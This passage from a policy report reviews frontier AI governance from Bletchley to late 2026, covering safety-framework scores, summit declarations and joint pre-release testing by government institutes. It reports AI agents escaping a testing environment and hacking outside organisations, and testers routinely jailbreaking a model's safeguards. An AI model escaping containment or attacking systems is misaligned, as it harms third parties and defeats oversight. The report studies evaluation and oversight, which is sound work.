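In a more detailed study for the nonprofit SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing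 it. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

The benchmark's criteria go well beyond what companies agreed to at Seoul, and the researchers call it aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. A better comparison is the 54%, three times the median, that a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice from the other frameworks on every criterion. This would require no new science, because competitors have already written these practices down. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, the part closest to the Seoul pledge on thresholds. Many used words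 such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

The study is also limited because Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a careful company with a short framework may score lower than a careless one with a long framework. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. Companies can also depart from what they publish. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August no longer included them.

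The same large companies tend to do best on other voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the sixteen companies that eventually signed the American commitments of 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on such promises, took the top six places, each scoring at least 66%. They also hold six of the top seven places in the SaferAI ranking. The two studies' percentages are not comparable because they used different criteria.

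Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force, which is the clearest progress on the first proposal. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation in California. A company can hardly violate a framework in which it promised only to "consider" a pause, so enforcing companies' own commitments may encourage them to write vague ones.

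### Paris and New Delhi: a wider agenda

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, dropping the word "safety" from the title. The closing text, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, work, sustainability, and international cooperation. Safety appears under trustworthy AI, alongside openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics. The founding members also launched a platform to fund and share "public interest" AI, including data, audits and training, which made progress on the eighth proposal, about equity. The summit did not produce the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

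China and India were among 61 countries that signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, according to *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, from the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could hold back AI and said developers had to be free to take risks. The British government, by contrast, said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. A more demanding statement on safety might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would have increased US opposition.

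India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused on access, development and the use of AI for social good. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain, which had not all supported the same summit text since Bletchley. The declaration was voluntary and contained few commitments on frontier risks, which helped it win support. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

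Some frontier developers also committed voluntarily in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. The second commitment is relevant to equity and to the fifth proposal, on testing models under real conditions of use, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. Neither commitment affects whether a company may release a model.

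By this point, the summits had addressed equity more thoroughly than any other item on the list. Company thresholds were the only form of proof of safety, and governments had made no progress on standards for failure rates.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments again took up the risks of frontier AI after a series of accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

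Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. It carries 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The counts may differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

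The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols that require testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

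The leaders' statement calls on companies to make tests "mandatory", but a company can make a test compulsory only for itself. Giving the tests the legal footing that participants at Bletchley had discussed would require governments to write the law, which the leaders did not promise to do. Reaching one of the statement's thresholds would lead to a meeting of states, whereas under the gates discussed in 2023, a model that failed would have stayed unreleased. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no binding tests.

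Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, criticised the whole approach. He argued that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on as before, and that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks. He said the companies' irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced billions in fines, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

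The record since 2023 supports Spielkamp on speed, since the binding rules on safety frameworks came from Brussels and California. It gives less support to the idea that domestic law is enough. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders. A country like Singapore has little power over a model that a company trains in California, so it can gain from an international institution even if one takes years to build. Governments can also enforce their existing laws while they negotiate, so Spielkamp's proposal is compatible with the leaders'.

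### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. They produced a text that the French call the Paris Call and the Dutch call the Paris Declaration. It is separate from the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025.

Sources disagree on the number of signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the Canadian government announced ten companies and six states, leaving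 out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, gives the same totals and names Japan's Sakana AI as the tenth company.

The shorter list of states is probably right. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that leaders of eight countries joined Macron's meeting but only six states signed. Those eight and France are the nine countries on the Dutch list, which suggests that Dutch officials counted everyone present. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Stubb confirmed Finland's support for the text, but mentions only that the British and Japanese prime ministers took part. Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The text remains open to new signatories, so Britain or Japan could still join.

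The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and risk assessments. This would make it easier for governments that test the same model to compare their results, which has been a problem since 2023. The signatories want existing groups such as the Network of AI safety institutes to help.

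Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models. Their promise on outside testing is weaker than what the leaders had asked for in September. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators little access today could continue to do so. The Call, which no company had signed, included mandatory testing before release, but the later text that companies signed left it out.

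The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This could be a strong promise in a country with demanding standards, but it requires nothing extra in a country without any.

The two texts compare with the Bletchley list as follows:

| Proposal from 2023 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
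|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal footing, common standards | Common standards; "mandatory" tests, but no promise of a law | Common technical standards; compliance with national ones; clearer legal liability |
| 2. Proof of safety before release | Tests before release, with no pass mark | No pass mark or presumption of danger |
| 3. Government tests during training | Not included | Oversight by national authorities "across the model lifecycle" |
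| 4. Limits on failure rates | Not included | Not included; shared classification of incidents only |
| 5. Tests in deployment, off-switch | Human control in general terms | Shutdown mechanisms for operations within the developer's control |
| 6. Open models | Not included | Accepts that users can strip out safeguards; wants to keep the benefits of open models |
| 7. Elections | Not included | Not included |
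| 8. Equity | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | Evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions |

The proposal for an off-switch has changed most since 2023. At Bletchley, participants wanted one for AI in critical infrastructure. In Paris, developers promised to be able to shut down their own models, including during training and internal use, where the accidents of 2026 had happened. The promise cannot cover an open model that someone else has downloaded. The most obvious omission from the Paris text is a common limit on risk. Ministers in Seoul had agreed to develop shared thresholds thirty months earlier, but Stanciuc found none in the text, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. According to Libnanews, the French communiqué included neither a timetable nor sanctions.

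### Who signed

Stronger demands on frontier AI have come with shorter lists of signatories:

| Text | Signatories | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries | No | Yes | No |
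| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | No |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 6 countries (9 on the Dutch list) | No | No | Only on the Dutch list |

Only ten of the 28 Bletchley countries appear on the Call's launch list: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other ten signatories had not signed at Bletchley in their own right, although four of them (Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Latvia) belong to the EU, which had signed as a body. France, Japan and India were missing from the launch list, as were the three countries in the table. The shorter list of Paris Declaration signatories has six countries, three of which had signed at Bletchley (Canada, France and the Netherlands).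 If Britain and Japan also signed the Declaration, the number of Bletchley countries rises to five. Bahrain, Finland and Norway, the other countries on the six-country list, had already backed the Call, as had Canada and the Netherlands, so France was the only new government on that list.

The absence of the United States and China from both texts matters more than the number of signatories, because most frontier developers are based in one or the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in Macron's meeting, but his government did not sign the declaration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so it covers some American models. Google and Meta did not. A company's signature is also a limited substitute for a government's. Mistral, for example, signed at Seoul, had not published the framework it promised there by late 2025, and signed again in Paris.

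Britain's absence from the Call is harder to explain, since Britain had started the series of summits. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to Stanciuc. If he hoped to include the United States and China in that agreement, he may have preferred not to sign a text that neither had signed.

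In one Paris commitment that goes beyond the Bletchley list, the signatories promise to share information on serious incidents and support rapid alert systems. These measures respond to accidents that the 2023 participants had hoped to prevent. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had argued that company safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate if it failed. He proposed a public registry where developers, cloud providers and agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action and what they would then do. In Paris, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Until they create one, a government warned about an escaped model will not necessarily know how others intend to respond.

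## Testing before release: the summit's plan and the British and American institutes

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing frontier models before and after release. Sunak said that until then only the companies had tested their new models for safety, and that governments shouldn't rely on them to "mark their own homework", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

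The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as participants the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China and India had joined the Declaration the day before, but neither is on this list. Axios counted both as participants, apparently because it confused the two texts.

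### What the governments planned

Under the plan, developers remain responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders also evaluate the models. They plan to invest in their own testing capability, "depending on their circumstances", to work on best practices, staff exchanges and shared methods, and to develop shared standards "in due course". The participants set no dates and did not say which models they would test, and no company promised to provide a model.

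The plan made governments responsible for the outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies on the list were American, Mistral was French, and Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London. The United States was therefore responsible for most of the models, while seven of the ten countries had no company on the list. Those seven kept the right to protect their citizens from models released on their territory, but the plan gave them no access to the models before release.

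Such countries would therefore depend on other governments' results. Governments plan to share these with countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Under that condition, the most alarming results are the easiest to justify withholding. For example, American testers might find that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. If the company were about to launch the model in Japan, the Japanese government would want to know, but a detailed account of the finding could itself help an attacker, so the American government could cite safety to withhold it.

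The partners' public statements varied in enthusiasm. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised that the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep". Singapore agreed to build testing tools with Britain. Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the British institute, and Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

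### How the two institutes were set up

Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, announced in April 2023, into a permanent institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the Taskforce's initial budget as £100 million. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute still needed it, and gave the institute priority access to public supercomputers. By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

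The British government said a state body should do this work because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models, and because some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments have.

The United States placed its institute in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It had less money than its British counterpart, which Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the only well-resourced institute of its kind. But it could borrow experts from other federal agencies. When it tested OpenAI's o1 model, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with the biology tests.

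Neither institute could block the release of a model or require a company to submit one for testing. The British government said that its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The American institute also needed a company's consent, because Biden's executive order required companies to report the results of their own tests but not to let the government run tests. Companies may be more open with a tester that cannot punish them, but they can also refuse to be tested.

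### How an outside test works

The published methods of the two institutes describe roughly this sequence:

1. *Choosing a model.* The British institute cannot test every model, so it estimates which ones are most likely to have harmful capabilities. It considers how much computing power went into training and how widely people will be able to use the model.
2. *Agreeing on access.* The company voluntarily lets the testers use an unreleased model. The American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover testing before and after release, but are not fully public, according to AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing*.
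3. *Receiving a version.* The company may still change the model before launch, so the testers' results may not apply exactly to the model the public gets.
4. *Doing a trial run.* Staff try a small set of tasks, read the results by hand and fix faults in their prompts and software. If they skip this step, a model may fail because the software misreads its answers, and it will look less dangerous than it is.
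5. *Running the full tests.* Staff test the model in a few domains, such as biology or cyberattacks.
6. *Giving feedback.* The institute shares its findings with the company before release. The British institute does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate.
7. *Publishing.* The institute releases some of the results and withholds proprietary or sensitive information.

In the fifth step, testers can put questions to the model, have an expert probe it, try to break its safeguards, or run it as an agent, meaning that the model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. For an agent test, the testers' software sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model returns a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps.

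The British institute also planned "human uplift" evaluations, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with existing tools such as a search engine. Neither of the two joint tests in 2024 included one.

The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, for instance by training a model on the test questions. This makes international cooperation harder, because other governments need those details to adopt the same method or judge whether a British result is reliable. Governments can exchange the details privately, but this takes more trust than reading a published standard.

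### The memorandum and the two joint tests

On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their institutes. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allowed. They also planned at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model", according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Contracts could limit sharing if a company made confidentiality a condition of access.

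In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested two unreleased models. These were an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes had access to each model for a "limited period" and reported their findings to the company before release.

The institutes each ran their own tests on both models and worked together on the methods and interpretation. The tests of Claude covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The tests of o1 covered all of these except safeguards. The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

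| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison models | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o |
| US: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber tasks solved | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improvement of other AI models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
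| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Published | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |

Most of the differences were small. The clearest gain was in the American cyber test, where o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that the model had ten attempts at each challenge and needed only one success. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10). o1 scored 45% with ten attempts, but averaged 34.5% on single attempts. Ten attempts are realistic for an attacker who can easily check whether a method has worked, but less so for one whose first failure would raise an alarm.

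The samples were also small. The American institute gave a standard error of about 8 percentage points for o1's score of 45%, so a different set of 40 challenges could have produced a noticeably different result. The British test had only 13 tasks at apprentice level, meaning one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience, so a gap of ten points there is little more than one task. The summary of the institutes' report gives o1's score at this level as 46%, the same as the best comparison model, but the detailed results and NIST's page give 36%.

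The upgraded Claude's score on the British apprentice tasks also rose, from 36% in November to 46% in December, when the institutes used it as a comparison for o1. Its score on the American challenges rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one challenge. Changes to the testers' software or scoring may explain the increases. If one institute can get scores ten points apart for the same model within a month, two countries with different software will have even more trouble comparing their scores.

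Only the American institute published biology results. It tested Claude with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and Claude scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables. But when the testers gave it software for analysing biological data, it outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Testing it without that software would have underestimated its abilities. Britain withheld its biology findings for both models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments agreed about one of the risks that had worried them most at Bletchley.

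Both institutes could routinely get past Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. NIST points out that developers and jurisdictions, including the United States and Britain, differ on what counts as a harmful request. Two governments could therefore disagree on whether a model had failed, even if they agreed on what it did.

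The institutes wrote that neither report indicated whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They had tested a narrow set of skills in a short time, and expected users to find better ways of drawing out the models' abilities. OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of its final safeguards and had trouble using tools. The testers adapted their software to compensate, but thought a better-optimised version might score higher. Only two of the British institute's cyber tasks were at expert level, and none required the skills of a state's hackers. The tests could show that a model was roughly as capable as its predecessors, but not the upper limit of its abilities.

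The public learned the results only after release, four weeks later for Claude and thirteen days later for o1. The companies had the findings in time to act on them, but the institutes did not publish what, if anything, the companies changed. Still, in 2024 two governments examined unreleased frontier models together for the first time and published enough detail for outsiders to find the flaws in their methods, which was more than the testing statement had required.

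### The problem of access

These tests took place a year after Bletchley, and for much of that year it was unclear whether companies would cooperate. The British government had announced in 2023 that leading companies would give its Taskforce "priority access" to their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first* names the companies as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and says they committed to giving access before release. The government's paper on the new institute said only that the government would "seek" the same access for the institute.

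In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the British institute test their models before release. Only Google DeepMind had done so, according to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without a test by the British institute. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

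Clegg's argument was consistent with the Bletchley plan, which made each government responsible for the models built in its own country. Having eleven governments repeat one test would also be wasteful. But his argument depended on the American institute testing Meta's models and sharing the results. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta, to test their models before release.

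The British institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, gave a more positive account in May 2024. It said it had tested a frontier model before deployment and seen "real engagement" from leading companies. This does not contradict Politico, because that one model could have come from Google DeepMind. The institute later reported several pre-deployment tests, so access did improve during 2024, but companies still decided when to give it.

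In 2025, AI developers were still not required to share their models for evaluation, as Hersey (2025) noted in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*. By then, civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind, the most cooperative company in Politico's account, was breaking its commitments in the way it released new models. OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies. In 2026, the American institute also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Today's *US testing agreements expand pre-release AI model oversight*.

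In September 2026, Britain's institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 for testing, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that week after months of talks, but it had no access to Mythos 5.1 either.

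Anthropic did not reject outside testing in general. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the company promised "wide-ranging access" at about the same time to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Clark has also called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own. That risk is a good reason for governments to agree on a method, but it hardly explains why a company would skip the institute that CEPA considers furthest ahead. Anthropic's decision also raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review future frontier models.

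### Dependence on the country that builds the model

Both institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025. On 14 February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

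The original plan was broader and included bias, privacy and effects on democracy among the institute's priorities. In an early study, the institute asked a language model to recommend careers to teenagers interested in French and history. The model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent, but only 13% when they were less well off. This kind of research fits poorly with the security focus that Kyle described. Despite the narrower remit, the UK AI Security Institute still lists pre-release testing among its main tasks.

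The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remained in NIST. It is the government's main contact for companies on AI testing. Dropping "safety" from the name suggests different priorities, but CAISI's new agreements with three companies show that the US government still wanted to examine models before release.

In June 2026, the Trump administration showed how much control it had over other countries' access to AI by ordering Anthropic to bar all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended access for all customers, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The administration cited national security without publicly specifying the danger. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that the administration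 and Anthropic disagreed about a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. The restrictions were temporary, and Washington later lifted those on Fable 5.

An order that excludes all foreigners excludes evaluators at allied institutes as well as attackers. If the administration made no exceptions, British testers lost access too. The Bletchley participants had planned for some governments to rely on others for tests, but not for one government to cut the others off from a model after its release.

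The order came days before the G7 summit in Evian, France, where partner governments criticised it to varying degrees. According to Financial Express, President Macron accepted that advanced models could pose security risks, but called the American decision "a bad thing" in some respects and warned that an overly nationalist approach could undermine cooperation. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and that the episode showed the need to "build out and diversify". Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, was more conciliatory and stressed that Europe and the United States used each other's technology.

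Ten days before the restriction, the White House had published an executive order on how it would examine new models. Companies can voluntarily let the US government preview "covered models" before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. In August, the White House reviewed its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In September, organisations from the American left and right asked for its release and warned of a loss of public trust.

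The American government can argue for keeping its thresholds and tests secret, because a company could stay just below a published threshold or prepare for published tests. Britain keeps parts of its own methods confidential for similar reasons. But the American government sees most frontier models first, so its secrecy has wider consequences. Unless it shares its methods privately, allies cannot judge what an American test covered or whether they need to run their own.

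On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI safety. They will exchange information on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and will share sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, their intelligence-sharing arrangement with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They also plan to work on interoperable standards that would help each country recognise the other's security practices, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

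However, the two governments promised less on joint testing than Britain and the United States had in 2024. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, whereas the earlier memorandum included a plan for at least one joint test. The partnership lets them pool their experts and avoid duplicating work, but they cannot use it to obtain an American model that its developer or the US government decides to withhold.

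## Joint tests by several countries

Institutes can compare their testing methods on models that are already available, so they do not need early access for this. Several governments began doing so together in late 2024, in the main attempt to carry out the plan made at Bletchley to work on shared testing methods.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group behind these exercises, grew out of the Seoul summit, where governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. Ten institutes and government offices launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United States was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments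 of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Kenya joined the Network but was not part of the Bletchley testing plan, while Germany and Italy were part of that plan but are represented in the Network by the EU.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common best practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can withhold a test result without breaking a promise. The members describe themselves as technical organisations, and the statement gives the Network no power over companies or its own members. The EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act, but that power comes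 from European law and the other nine members cannot use it.

### The three exercises

Between October 2024 and July 2025, the members carried out three joint exercises, the third in two parts. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes) describes the first, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) the second, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) the third.

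| | First: pilot | Second: languages | Third: fraud and data leaks | Third: cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | UK, EU, Australia |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models acting as agents | Two unnamed open models acting as agents |
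| Material | Three public benchmarks | 699 English prompts and their translations | 156 tasks per language | 119 hacking challenges |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 | Not varied |
| Runs | Not stated | One | One | Ten attempts per challenge |
| Grading | Comparison with known answers | One AI model and human annotators | Two AI models and human annotators | Whether the agent found a hidden string |

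The American institute helped lead the pilot but is not named as a participant in the second or third exercise, and the reports do not explain why. However, the cyber testers used its software for one of their two sets of challenges.

### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot just before the launch so that members would have results to discuss in San Francisco. They chose benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) on which the best models already had near-perfect scores. They wanted to learn about the testing process rather than about Llama, the open Meta model they tested.

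One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's.

The institutes shared their code and read one another's transcripts to find out why. They had used different software to extract the final answer from the model's text and set different limits on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model could write. If a model works out that the answer is 42 but reaches its limit before writing this down, the software marks it wrong. The software may also miss an answer written in a format it isn't programmed to recognize. After the institutes fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

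On 1,000 problems, Singapore's first score would mean 101 wrong answers and its corrected score only 38, so more than 60% of the apparent errors came from the test rather than the model. If GSM8K measured a dangerous skill, and each government required extra safeguards for any model scoring at least 95%, only the United States would have required them based on the first set of scores. After the correction, Singapore would have required them too, but Britain, at 94.8%, still would not. The British and American margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) are too small to explain the remaining gap between their scores.

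The institutes deliberately used different prompts on a second benchmark, SQuAD2.0. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so the benchmark can show whether a model invents things. The F1 scores below combine how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
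|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, with extra time spent improving them | 82.7 |

Testers use the term "elicitation" for this effort to get the best out of a model. None of the three scores is wrong. A basic prompt gives a better idea of what an ordinary user will get, while an improved one comes closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. For dangerous capabilities, the score from the improved prompt usually matters more, so an institute that puts less work into its prompts may conclude that a model is safer than it is. The members discussed the trade-offs and found that a range of scores from several levels of effort described the model better than any single score.

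The American institute also ran a third benchmark in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers gave it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, whom the Network could supply.

### Translation and grading

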